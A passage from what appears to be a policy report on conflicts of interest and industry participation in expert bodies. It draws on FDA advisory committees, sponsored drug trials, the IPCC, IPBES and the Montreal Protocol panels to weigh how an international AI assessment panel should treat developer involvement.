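Company involvement can also damage trust in sound research. Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, asked 526 US adults about a planned study of whether small amounts of trans fats in food are harmful. Each person read about a randomly chosen combination of four possible partners: the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group. Participants then rated statements about, for example, whether the partners would hide unwelcome findings, and the researchers combined the ratings into a fairness score from 1 to 7.

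Including Kellogg's lowered perceived fairness by 0.92 points (interval about 0.70 to 1.14). A second experiment asked 627 people about a study of possible benefits from genetically modified grains, and including Kellogg's lowered perceived fairness by 0.73 points. People who thought the research less fair were also less willing to use it. By lowering perceived fairness, including Kellogg's reduced willingness to rely on the results by 0.61 points in the first experiment (interval 0.46 to 0.79) and 0.44 in the second (0.32 to 0.61). Adding the campaign group raised perceived fairness by 0.41 points in the first experiment and 0.27 in the second, while adding the university had no clear effect.

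In a third experiment, 222 people explained their views in writing. When Kellogg's was a partner, 77 percent made a negative comment, compared with 28 percent when it was not. About 30 percent of those who read about Kellogg's expected the other partners to provide at least some check on it.

The same researchers' follow-up, *Conflict of Interest Mitigation Procedures May Have Little Influence* (2019), tested whether safeguards could offset the loss of perceived fairness. Among 1,263 participants, replacing the campaign group with Kellogg's as Purdue's partner lowered perceived fairness by 1.02 points. An arm's-length agreement that protected the university's scientists from the other partners raised it by 0.42 points (interval 0.22 to 0.63). An independent advisory board raised it by 0.28 (0.08 to 0.47), and a promise to publish all the data by 0.17 (−0.03 to 0.37).

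A second experiment, with 1,076 people, found that two or three safeguards did no better than one. The best-rated arrangement with Kellogg's scored 5.20, lower than the 5.51 for the worst-rated arrangement without it.

The paper's title is slightly too pessimistic, since a few sentences explaining the arm's-length agreement recovered about two-fifths of the loss. Of the arrangements tested, that agreement is also the closest to a separate forum, because it keeps the company away from the science without expelling it. But the company remained a research partner throughout, and the experiments didn't test a company that only gave advice. The participants were members of the public judging food research, whereas an AI panel also needs acceptance from governments and developers, and a developer may consider its own exclusion unfair.

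### Votes on drug committees

The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks committees of outside scientists to vote on a drug before it decides whether to approve it. Some of these scientists have consulted for the company that makes the drug or own its shares. Lurie, Almeida and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, read the transcripts of 221 meetings held from 2001 to 2004. At 73 percent of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant declared a financial conflict. Recusal was rare, at about 1 percent of attendances.

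Lurie and colleagues compared the votes of members with and without conflicts at the same meeting, but only 76 meetings had a yes-or-no vote on a product that suited the analysis. Members with any conflict were 1.10 times as likely to vote for the drug (interval 1.03 to 1.17). Oddly, the effect came from members with ties to competitors, who were 1.20 times as likely to do so (1.12 to 1.28). Members with ties to the sponsor were 0.74 times as likely, but with only 11 usable meetings the interval ran from 0.39 to 1.39, which is compatible with a sizeable bias in either direction.

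Removing everyone with a conflict would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8, but it would not have changed the majority at any of them. The result was different at a 2005 meeting outside the sample, on three painkillers with possible heart risks. Members who had consulted for the makers cast 93 percent of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56 percent for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. Conflicts seem to change outcomes only when the rest of a committee is closely divided, which is also when its advice matters most.

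A larger study, *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members over 15 years. Members with financial ties only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour that members without ties had (p = 0.03). If 60 percent of members without ties voted in the sponsor's favour, about 69 percent of members with ties only to the sponsor would do so. Members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone had 4.97 times the odds (p = 0.005), which would raise the share to about 88 percent. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors had 1.16 times the odds, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.48).

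Pham-Kanter concludes that exclusive ties bias votes but ties to several firms do not. A plausible reason is that an expert who works for the whole industry has no single client to please. The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014) offers some support for this, reporting that members who had received honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to favour the sponsor than members with no ties.

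But the main contrast, between exclusive and mixed ties, is less certain than it looks. The intervals implied by the p-values are about 1.04 to 2.14 for exclusive ties and 0.77 to 1.75 for mixed ones, and they overlap so much that the two groups might not differ at all. A body that admitted experts because they had many industry clients would be relying on weak evidence.

The causes are uncertain too. Companies probably invite scientists who already like their drug onto their advisory boards, so some of these members might have voted yes without any payment. The votes also aren't evidence of who was right. Earlier work for the FDA by ERG, a consultancy, found no statistically significant link between members' ties and their votes from 2001 to 2008. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) describes later research that found ties had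 little practical effect on outcomes. These results are consistent with Pham-Kanter's if ties shift some individual votes but seldom enough to change the majority.

### Guidelines and advisory reports

Studies of written advice are a closer match for an AI panel than studies of FDA votes, because the panel would write a report rather than vote on one product at a time. Nejstgaard and colleagues covered 21 such studies in a 2020 systematic review for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Advisory committee reports were 1.20 times as likely to make a favourable recommendation when there were conflicts of interest (confidence interval 0.99 to 1.45). For clinical guidelines, which tell doctors how to treat a condition, the figure was 1.26 (0.93 to 1.69). Both intervals include 1, which would mean no effect. Combining these documents with opinion pieces and literature reviews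 gave a figure of 1.26 with an interval that excludes 1 (1.09 to 1.44).

The guideline result alone leaves the influence of conflicts uncertain, as *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* concludes. But all the estimates point in the same direction and are similar in size, so a modest bias is a better guess than none. The reviewers could only observe associations, however, and the measured effect is probably too small if many authors hide their ties. The same article cites an earlier review in which 32 percent of guideline authors had undisclosed financial conflicts.

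Rules about membership also fail in practice. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* examined 41 organisations that said most members of a guideline committee must be free of conflicts. Of these, 25 had issued a guideline in which most members disclosed financial ties to biomedical companies. A cap on members with industry ties, such as the one Morse and colleagues proposed for the UN panel's working groups, would need someone outside the panel to check that it was followed.

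### Who paid for the studies

Even a committee without conflicts of interest has to read research that someone funded. In a Cochrane review last updated in 2017, Lundh and colleagues compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the update drew on 75 papers that compared more than 8,000 trials. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

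The evidence about harms is less clear. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* cites the earlier version of the review, in which sponsored studies were less likely to find harms. In the update, the interval for harms ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsored studies could be either less or more likely to find them.

Lundh and colleagues also found that sponsored trials did not look worse on standard quality checks, such as how well they concealed which patients received which treatment. A careful reader would therefore miss much of the bias. It can enter before the trial starts, through the choice of a weak comparison treatment or a convenient outcome to measure, and after it ends, through the choice of what to publish.

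*Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined 192 trials that compared statins, which lower cholesterol, with each other or with other drugs. When the maker of the drug under test had paid for the trial, the odds of a result favouring that drug were about 20 times higher, although the confidence interval was very wide (4.4 to 93). Of the 95 trials that disclosed industry funding, only 20 described the sponsor's role. In 19 of those, the sponsor had supplied the drug, analysed data or helped with the paper.

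The pattern persists in more recent trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92 percent of trials funded wholly by industry favoured the sponsor's product, against 80 percent of those with mixed funding. Part of this gap may have an innocent explanation, since companies tend to pay for large trials only when they expect a drug to succeed. The share of favourable results was almost the same for trials with and without an industry author. The trials were also hard for outsiders to check, since only 5 of the 409 with industry sponsorship made their data available outright.

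The most extreme case comes from research on the chemical bisphenol A, an ingredient of some plastics and can linings that acts weakly like the hormone oestrogen. Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes reviewed the published animal studies of low doses in *An Extensive New Literature Concerning Low-Dose Effects of Bisphenol A* (2005). Of 104 government-funded studies, 94 reported a significant effect, while none of the 11 industry-funded studies did. If funding had made no difference and the studies were independent, the odds against such a split would be more than a billion to one.

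The studies were not fully independent, and the count has other weaknesses. A "significant effect" could be any measurable change, harmful or not. Academic laboratories may leave negative results unpublished, which would inflate the share of government-funded studies reporting an effect. Vom Saal had also published some of the early findings of low-dose effects, so his scientific reputation was at stake. But he and Hughes found that some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that responds poorly to oestrogen. Even if conducted honestly, such a study has little chance of finding the effect. Disputes over the weedkiller glyphosate have also been partly about the difference between company studies and independent ones.

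### Bias through seats and bias through evidence

The table puts the main results side by side. A ratio of 1 would mean that industry ties made no difference.

| Route | Study | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats | Lurie and colleagues | Votes for a drug by members with and without any conflict | 1.10 |
| Seats | Nejstgaard and colleagues | Favourable committee reports, with and without conflicts | 1.20 |
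| Seats | Nejstgaard and colleagues | Favourable clinical guidelines, with and without conflicts | 1.26 |
| Evidence | Lundh and colleagues | Favourable efficacy results, sponsored and other studies | 1.27 |
| Evidence | Lundh and colleagues | Favourable conclusions, sponsored and other studies | 1.34 |
| Evidence | vom Saal and Hughes | Studies reporting an effect, government-funded and industry-funded | 94 of 104 against 0 of 11 |

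Except for bisphenol A, the ratios are similar and their intervals overlap. Conflicted experts and sponsored studies seem to favor the company by roughly similar amounts. But a biased study can affect a decision more than an expert with one vote can, because it can influence everyone who reads it.

Suppose 13 members of a body vote independently, each with a 50 percent chance of voting yes. If three have ties that raise their chance to 60 percent, the chance of a majority for yes rises from 50 to 57 percent. If biased evidence raises all 13 members' chance to 60 percent, the chance of a majority for yes rises to 77 percent. Real members influence each other and don't accept every study they read, so the true gap between the two effects could be smaller or larger. The calculation also assumes a vote, and a single member with ties has more power in a body that works by consensus.

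The calculation suggests that keeping companies off a panel is worthwhile but addresses the smaller part of the problem. Replacing three members who have company ties would cost little if other qualified people were available, and Lurie and colleagues found that 7 of the 16 FDA committees kept their conflict rates at or below 20 percent. Correcting biased evidence costs far more because it requires paying for independent studies.

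FDA meetings also show how companies can exert influence through a forum. Each meeting includes a session where members of the public may speak but not vote, much as stakeholders would in an AI forum. Of 771 speakers, 37 percent disclosed a conflict of interest, a higher rate than among the voting members. Of the speakers' conflicts, 89 percent were with the sponsor. Sponsors had flown speakers to meetings on 47 occasions. In 32 cases, a patient group that testified had taken money from a company with a stake in the decision.

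The rules encouraged these speakers to disclose conflicts but did not require it. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, note a similar gap on the committees themselves, where the FDA has paid less attention to the ties of patient and consumer representatives than to those of scientists. An AI forum with separate seats for companies and civil society could have the same problem if developers fund some of the civil society groups. Members of both the forum and the panel should therefore declare their interests.

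### From medicine to AI

No study of AI has yet produced an equivalent of the 1.27 ratio for drug trials, but research has found some of the same mechanisms. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes between anonymous models, before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would on average overstate their quality by about two standard errors, and a reader who saw only that score could not detect the error. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes in the same ranking, so they had an interest too.

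OpenAI reported in December 2024 that its model o3 had solved about 25 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. When Epoch AI, the research organisation that created the test, ran the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10 percent. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better supporting software or a different set of the problems. Both scores could be accurate, so a panel needs the test conditions as well as the score. A single comparison cannot show how common such gaps are.

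Companies also influence which questions researchers study. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues compared 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five large developers and six universities. The companies increasingly focused on aligning and testing models before release, and gave less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. Even if every paper is sound, a panel that summarises the published literature would know more about some risks than others, partly because of what developers chose to fund.

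The effect sizes found in medicine probably do not carry over to AI. Researchers can estimate bias in drug trials because governments and universities test many of the same drugs. For an unreleased AI model, there may be no independent study to compare with the developer's. Drug companies must also register most trials in advance and give regulators detailed data, while AI developers face much weaker requirements. Selective reporting could therefore be worse in AI than in medicine, although nobody has measured it.

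The finding about ties to several firms is especially risky to apply to AI. A drug company's rival often gains if a committee rejects the drug, so an expert with both as clients has interests that may cancel out. AI developers compete for customers, but many of them would be hurt by a finding that advanced models are dangerous. An academic with grants from three developers may therefore be no more neutral than one with a grant from only one. FDA members' ties were also mostly consulting work and investments, whereas a developer's employee depends on the company for a salary and often owns its shares. Employment could therefore have a larger effect than any of the ties in the FDA studies.

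The direction of the bias is also harder to predict for AI. A drug's sponsor nearly always wants a yes vote, so researchers know which results to count as favourable. An AI developer may have reasons to overstate a risk as well as to understate it, so favourable results would be harder to identify. For a fair comparison, researchers would give a developer and an outside group the same model and the same question about risk, register both groups' methods in advance, and repeat the exercise across many models.

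## The climate and biodiversity panels, IPCC and IPBES

The work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN created in 1988, resembles that of an AI panel much more than any drug committee's work does. Its authors review a whole field of research for almost every government in the world, and some very large companies stand to lose money from their findings. Proposals for an international AI body often use the IPCC as a model, but the IPCC doesn't separate industry from the science. It has no forum for companies, and a few of its authors work for oil producers.

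### Who does what at the IPCC

The "panel" in the IPCC's name consists of governments. They elect a bureau, which picks the scientists who write the reports. Three working groups cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change, and mitigation, or ways to cut emissions. The table applies the six stages to the procedures in IPCC (2013).

| Stage | Who is responsible | Where a company can take part |
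|---|---|---|
| Setting questions | Experts draft an outline at a scoping meeting; governments agree it | The bureau can invite experts with a stakeholder background |
| Supplying evidence | Lead authors gather the research | Any expert can send material to the lead authors |
| Reviewing drafts | Experts first, then experts and governments together | Company experts can register as reviewers |
| Writing | Lead authors, whom the bureau selects | Governments and observer organisations can nominate company employees |
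| Concluding | Lead authors answer for the content of their chapters | Only through employees who are lead authors |
| Approving | Governments | No vote; industry associations can attend as observers |

The IPCC's observer organisations include industry associations such as IPIECA, which represents oil and gas companies. These associations can nominate authors, but the IPCC bureau chooses them. For the last full cycle of reports, the bureau chose 721 authors from 2,858 nominations, according to *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026). About 80 percent of the 2022 mitigation report's authors worked at universities or research institutes. Another 6 percent, or roughly 14 people, worked at companies including Saudi Aramco, Chevron and Toyota.

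That share is smaller than the Oxford proposal would have allowed in the working groups of the UN's AI panel. But no rule keeps the IPCC's share low. The bureau must aim for a range of views, regions, experience and gender, and it could do that with more company authors or with none.

Review is the stage most open to stakeholders. According to the InterAcademy Partnership's *IPCC Key points for understanding its role and functioning*, the IPCC accepts anyone who registers as an expert reviewer unless they fail to show a relevant qualification. The 2021 report on physical science received more than 78,000 comments from experts and governments, which its authors had to deal with, so the flooding that worried Wagner is a real possibility here. As a partial defence, the IPCC publishes the drafts, every comment and the authors' replies once a report is final. If an oil company asks for a change,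 anyone can later look up the request and see how the authors handled it. US regulators lacked this defence in the air pollution study, where industry made most of its contacts informally.

### The conflict-of-interest policy

The IPCC worked for more than twenty years without a policy on conflicts of interest. It adopted one after the InterAcademy Council, a body representing science academies, reviewed its procedures in *Climate change assessments* (2010). The issue came up because the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, advised green energy companies and sat on their boards, as the Lincoln Daily News (2010) reported. Unlike oil companies, these companies stood to gain from alarming findings about the climate. Pachauri replied that he had been cleared of any conflict and had given away the fees.

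Governments adopted the IPCC's conflict of interest policy in May 2011 and the procedures for applying it that November. The current version (IPCC, 2024) requires lead authors, review editors, bureau members and the working groups' professional staff to declare their interests. The IPCC's *Conflict of Interest Disclosure Form* (2024) covers jobs, consulting, research funding, shares, patents, expert testimony and seats on the boards of companies or campaign groups. Authors must also name whoever pays for their IPCC travel and say whether the report could hurt the interests of close relatives or colleagues.

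An author's form goes to the working group's support staff. Before the author starts work, the working group's bureau decides whether there is a conflict and whether the author can resolve it, for example by selling shares or sitting out some discussions. Authors report changes every year. They can appeal to a conflicts committee, which consists of the IPCC's elected leaders and two legal experts from UN agencies. Committee members must step aside from their own cases, but most of them are still insiders judging colleagues.

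An author with an unresolvable conflict of interest normally has to leave. The committee can make an exception for someone who offers a "unique contribution", if it can keep the conflict from harming the report. It must then publish the conflict and its reasons for keeping the author. This requirement looks like the most useful part of the policy for AI, because it makes a body explain in public why it needs a particular insider instead of assuming that it needs insiders in general.

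Almost everything else stays secret, because the IPCC keeps the forms confidential and destroys them five years after the cycle ends. Reports list authors' affiliations, so a reader can see that someone works for Chevron, but not that a professor consults for it. Consulting and advisory work were among the ties in Pham-Kanter's study of FDA votes, so the policy hides a kind of conflict that some evidence links to bias.

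The definition of a conflict of interest is also narrow, covering only cases where someone could gain directly and materially from a report's conclusions. Strong opinions count as bias, which the bureau is supposed to manage by choosing authors who disagree with each other. Past interests that can no longer affect behaviour don't count as conflicts. The policy doesn't cover expert reviewers or the contributing authors whom lead authors can enlist to help with a chapter, so a company scientist can contribute without filling in a conflict-of-interest form.

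### Line-by-line approval

Governments "accept" the long chapters of a report as a whole, without debating the wording, but they approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line. The summary is the part most officials and journalists read.

*Governmental Approval* describes how this works, drawing partly on sessions De Pryck observed between 2014 and 2022. Delegates from the member governments meet for about a week and go through the draft sentence by sentence, while the authors answer objections from a podium. If a few delegations remain unhappy with a sentence, they settle it with the authors in an informal "huddle". If many remain unhappy, the chair sets up a contact group led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. A sentence passes when nobody asks to speak. If governments can't agree on a sentence, the IPCC can record the dissent in a footnote or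 in the minutes, or governments can agree to delete the sentence.

The authors have no formal veto, but a change made without their consent would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. They can also threaten to resign. John Broome, a philosopher who worked on the 2014 synthesis report, recalled that delegates were close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice when authors made this threat, and the two sides reached agreement within a day. But authors are generally better able to block a false sentence than to prevent a true one from being deleted. A deletion doesn't make the rest of the summary wrong, so they have less reason to stake their reputations on it.

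Under a consensus rule, one government's objection can hold up a sentence. If 100 governments attend and each has an independent 1 percent chance of objecting to a given sentence, the chance that at least one objects is 63 percent. Under the Oxford proposal's two-thirds rule, a government that disliked a finding would find it much harder to block.

Governments also send written comments on the draft summary before they meet. Crippa and Bayer examined 3,646 comments on the 2022 mitigation summary and found that authors worked 31 percent of them into the text and deleted text in response to 8 percent. De Pryck judges that most government comments make the summary clearer, so these figures do not measure distortion. But a government's comments were more likely to succeed when academics from its own country were among the authors responsible for the passage. The chance of success was 43 percent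 when there were none and 63 percent when they made up about a third of those authors.

The pattern was strongest among university academics and did not clearly appear among authors who worked for ministries, companies or international organisations. Crippa and Bayer therefore suspect career incentives, such as research funding and official appointments, more than direct pressure. Their own experiment casts some doubt on this, because past authors who judged invented comments individually did not favour their home governments. If the career explanation is right, a rule against company ties would miss a similar problem in AI, where an academic may depend on a developer for grants or computing power without working for it.

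### The Berlin session of 2014

The best-known fight over a summary took place in Berlin in April 2014, when delegates from 107 countries met to approve the mitigation summary, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014). The draft sorted countries into four groups by income. The Center for American Progress compared a leaked copy with the approved text and listed these groups among the most conspicuous cuts.

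The deleted material showed that the most industrialised countries had contributed most to emissions since the industrial revolution, but that their emissions had begun to level off in the previous decade while those of upper-middle-income countries had grown rapidly. Governments were due to negotiate a new climate agreement in Paris the following year, and both findings could have weakened some governments' positions. *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics* (Pidcock, 2014) explains that rich countries disliked the emphasis on their historical responsibility, and emerging economies disliked being held responsible for recent growth. National Geographic (2014) reported that David Victor, an IPCC author, named Brazil, China, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia among the objectors. Delegates ran short of time and took the material out. It stayed in the full report and in a longer technical summary,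 which governments do not edit.

The authors then disagreed in public about how much harm this had done. Robert Stavins, who had coordinated a chapter, wrote within days that governments had demanded changes "on purely political, as opposed to scientific bases" and that some of them damaged the summary's scientific integrity. King's *Saudis accused of deleting part of UN climate science report* reports that Broome, who was also in Berlin, accused officials of having "mutilated" the summary. Victor and two colleagues complained in *Science* that a few countries could block findings that many scientists considered robust after years of review.

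Ottmar Edenhofer, a co-chair of the working group, rejected the charge. In a 2014 statement from his research institute, PIK's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*, he regretted that there was no agreement on how to present past climate policies but held that the summary still rested firmly on the science. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, who were also authors, defended the process itself. In an article summarised in SEI's *Political implications of data presentation*, they argue that calls to insulate the scientists oversimplify what happened, and that government approval is what distinguishes the IPCC's reports from other technical reports.

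Edenhofer is right that nothing false entered the summary, but omissions can also mislead. An official who read only the summary would have missed an important shift in where emissions were growing. Dubash and colleagues have a good point about the four income groups, since any way of grouping countries affects who looks responsible, but this is a better reason to show the data in several ways than to delete them. *UN climate report balances science and politics* (Ritter, 2014) reports that some developing countries wanted two categories instead of four, and the summary could have shown both.

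Other parts of the same text improved during the session. Delegates took up the section on framing early in the week, and authors expanded and clarified it to answer their questions, according to a Princeton University account in Energy Daily. Delegates reached the section on international cooperation after the fight over country groups and gave it much less time. It ended up shorter, with little controversial material left. In a later paper (Chan, Carraro and colleagues, 2016), Stavins, Edenhofer and their co-authors acknowledged the IPCC's unusual difficulties but still supported it as the most visible link between researchers and policymakers.

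### What approval buys and costs

De Pryck considers government approval one of the main reasons for the IPCC's high standing among policymakers. A government that has agreed to every line of a summary will find it awkward to dispute it in treaty negotiations. Approval also helps civil society groups, which can use the summaries as evidence in climate lawsuits.

Approving a summary may not bind the governments that most dislike its conclusions. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of warming, but had the minutes record that approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At that year's climate conference, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the report. Approval still gave other governments a text they could all use.

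Companies have no vote, but governments can represent commercial interests. *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus* (Hai, 2025) reports that fossil-fuel-producing countries succeeded in removing references to the need to phase out fossil fuels during approval of the most recent reports. The United Arab Emirates, which hosted the 2023 climate conference, could then claim there that there was "no science" behind demands for a phase-out. Where a state owns its oil company, as Saudi Arabia largely owns Aramco, government influence and company influence differ little in practice.

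A leaked draft of the 2023 summary also listed "vested interests" among the obstacles to ambitious change, but the final version did not mention them. Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find* quotes a journalist who concluded that those interests had deleted the phrase. Comparing the drafts shows that the phrase was removed, but not that a company asked for its removal. Summaries may not always err towards caution. Pielke's *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* describes a preprint that found them more extreme than the underlying chapters, although the preprint's data were not yet public when he wrote.

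Delay is a clearer drawback. Governments decide the timetable as well as the text, and at a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 they failed for the sixth time running to agree when the next three main reports should appear. Some governments want all three in 2028, to inform the next review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Others think this would rush authors who were selected only in August 2025, and would let the political calendar determine the science (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*). At a resumed session in early December, governments put off the question again (Carbon Brief, 2026, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*) and agreed only a partial budget for 2027 (Carbon Brief, 2026, *Q&A*).

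In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC, IPBES and dozens of other international bodies. The country had supplied 23 authors for the 2022 mitigation report and 540 of the government comments that Crippa and Bayer counted, more than any other country in both cases. American scientists can still become authors because observer organisations can nominate them. Russia has asked for "unconditional priority" for experts nominated by governments, according to IPCC (2026), which would make that route much less useful. An AI panel that took nominations only from governments could lose access to most of the people who know frontier models if one or two governments withdrew.

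### IPBES and the pesticide companies

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) dates from 2012 and copies much of the IPCC's structure, including line-by-line approval. The question of authors employed by companies arose almost immediately, in an assessment of bees and other pollinators.

The team of about 80 experts included one scientist from Bayer and one from Syngenta. Both companies sold neonicotinoids, insecticides that the EU had restricted in 2013 because of the risk to bees, and both were fighting the restrictions in court. In December 2014, Axel Hochkirch, Philip McGowan and Jeroen van der Sluijs objected in a letter to *Nature*. They argued that scientists funded by companies with a stake in the outcome should not be lead authors, and they called for clear rules. IPBES defended its choice in the same journal a month later, citing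 the authors' expertise, the balance of the whole team and the safeguards in its procedures.

Those safeguards were still incomplete when the work began. Officials had prepared a *Draft conflict of interest policy and procedures* for IPBES's first session, but governments did not adopt a policy until January 2015, when the authors were already writing. The critics therefore had a strong case about procedure, regardless of how the two scientists had acted.

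Governments approved the report in February 2016. Its summary stated that neonicotinoids harm pollinators in controlled experiments, sometimes fatally, and that recent evidence showed harm to wild pollinators under real field conditions. It also described the few field studies as conflicting and left the long-term effect on populations unresolved. The first two statements were unwelcome to the manufacturers, while the others suited them but were also a fair reading of the research at the time. Nobody can know how the text would have read without the two company scientists, and this is itself a problem because IPBES could not prove to a sceptic that they had made no difference.

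A later field trial suggests a better use of the companies' resources. Bayer and Syngenta paid for most of this large trial, which the UK's Centre for Ecology and Hydrology ran, publishing the results in 2017. The researchers found harm to honeybees in Hungary and Britain but not in Germany. The companies disputed the interpretation, but they did not control the conclusions and could not block their publication. The critics had asked IPBES for a similar arrangement, in which companies may contribute evidence and argue about it, but people without a stake decide what it means.

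IPBES did not adopt a general ban on company authors, and its assessment of business and biodiversity, which governments approved in February 2026, used authors from both the private sector and research. Under IPBES rules, governments and organisations nominate authors, and a panel of experts selects them. No more than a fifth of those selected may be organisations' nominees. This cap is based on who nominated an author, so it would not stop a government from nominating a company's employee.

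The argument for including company authors was stronger for the business assessment than for the pollinator report. Much of the business assessment deals with how firms can measure their effects on nature, which people inside firms know a lot about, and none of its findings threatened a particular product the way a finding on neonicotinoids did. The economic models also predict that the argument is stronger under these conditions. But companies as a group still had an interest in which measures the report favoured, since a lenient method would make most of them look better.

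### What "an IPCC for AI" would import

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, wants the largest AI research conference to build scientific consensus as the IPCC does, using long discussion instead of votes and standard terms for degrees of uncertainty. These practices would transfer easily, as would publishing review comments with the authors' replies, which would show what each developer had requested and whether the request was accepted. Bommasani accepts that the conference depends heavily on industry money and attendance, and expects conflict-of-interest rules to address this dependence. The IPCC's rules would probably not be enough, because the IPCC decides case by case whether employment by an interested company is a conflict and keeps most of its reasoning secret.

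The IPCC's rules on evidence would transfer badly to AI. IPCC authors work mainly from published research, much of it by universities and public agencies. They can use unpublished material only if they can justify it and reviewers can see it. This is a good rule for climate science, where no company owns the main measurements. Under the same rule, an AI panel would have to ignore a developer's internal test results unless the developer showed them to every reviewer who asked, including people from rival companies. An AI panel would need a confidential channel and a small group of vetted reviewers, and the IPCC's procedures offer no model for either.

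Slowness is another obstacle. Oweke notes that IPCC cycles take six to seven years and IPBES assessments about three. If the cost of developing a leading AI model keeps growing at its recent rate, it will rise about 43-fold in three years, and a report that took that long would describe systems that developers had long since replaced.

Line-by-line approval might also work worse for AI than for climate. Hai recorded which governments supported or opposed draft statements in the last two rounds of IPCC summaries, and found that their positions on the science followed their interests in climate negotiations. The main split was between older industrial powers and newer ones such as China and India. But on findings that were still uncertain, the large polluters were more likely to agree with each other, which let them weaken the text together. Hai calls this evidence only suggestive. If the pattern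 holds for AI, where much of the science of risk is uncertain, the United States and China could find it easier to agree on vague wording than on anything else. The UN's AI panel avoids this danger because it has no plenary of governments to approve its reports, but it also gives up some of the political commitment that approval brings.

The IPCC has never had a separate forum for industry, so its history can't show whether one works. It also offers little evidence about how far a body can rely on company knowledge, because climate scientists rarely need an oil company's help to measure the atmosphere. The technical panels of the ozone treaty did need companies' knowledge, and they made industry experts a regular part of their work.

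## Industry experts on the Montreal Protocol's technical panels

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a treaty that limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs most harmful ultraviolet light. The best known of these chemicals are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). In the Future of Life Institute's *Susan Solomon and Stephen Andersen on Saving the Ozone Layer* (2021), Andersen, a former US official who co-chaired the treaty's technology panel for many years, recalled that CFCs were first used as a safe refrigerant and later in aerosol sprays, foams and electronics cleaning. Within 15 years the treaty had cut ozone-depleting chemicals by about 95 percent. Company engineers helped write the technical advice behind those cuts as full members of the treaty's committees, and their record is the best argument against keeping industry in a separate forum.

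### Hazards and remedies

The Montreal Protocol requires governments to review its controls at least every four years with the help of expert panels. The Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Primer* describes how three panels divide the work. Atmospheric scientists on the Scientific Assessment Panel report on the state of the ozone layer, and a second panel covers the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment. Engineers on the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) report on substitutes for the harmful chemicals, including whether they work and what they cost. The panel that judges what industry can do is therefore separate from those that judge how bad the problem is.

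TEAP has about 20 members, many of whom chair its technical options committees. The five current committees, each with about 20 experts, cover foams, fire suppression, methyl bromide, medical and chemical uses, and refrigeration. TEAP (2007), a history by the panel's own members and associates, counted more than 900 contributors since 1989, 47 percent of them from industry. Their employers or sponsors pay for their time, which came to more than 4,000 working days in a typical year.

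Mostafa Tolba, who then headed the UN Environment Programme, let the technology panel (TEAP) organise itself differently from the other panels to attract industry experts. Its members can consider a new process before anyone has described it in a journal, whereas IPCC authors work mainly from published research. TEAP's committees write by consensus and must record minority views. TEAP can comment on a committee's report but can correct only factual or editorial errors, and governments do not rewrite the report. An engineer on a committee therefore supplies evidence, drafts the text and shares in the conclusion.

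### What the engineers knew

Edward Parson summarised the argument of his history of the treaty, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), in a 2002 article in Issues in Science and Technology, *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*. He compares TEAP with two American studies from 1979, which relied largely on surveys and interviews to learn what companies knew. The Rand Corporation concluded that the United States could cut its CFC use by at most 25 percent at any price, and a National Academy of Sciences committee put the limit at 50 percent. People who wanted deeper cuts did not know enough about the technology to rebut these figures. Ten years later, the treaty's panels reported that a cut of at least 95 percent in the main CFCs was technically feasible by 2000.

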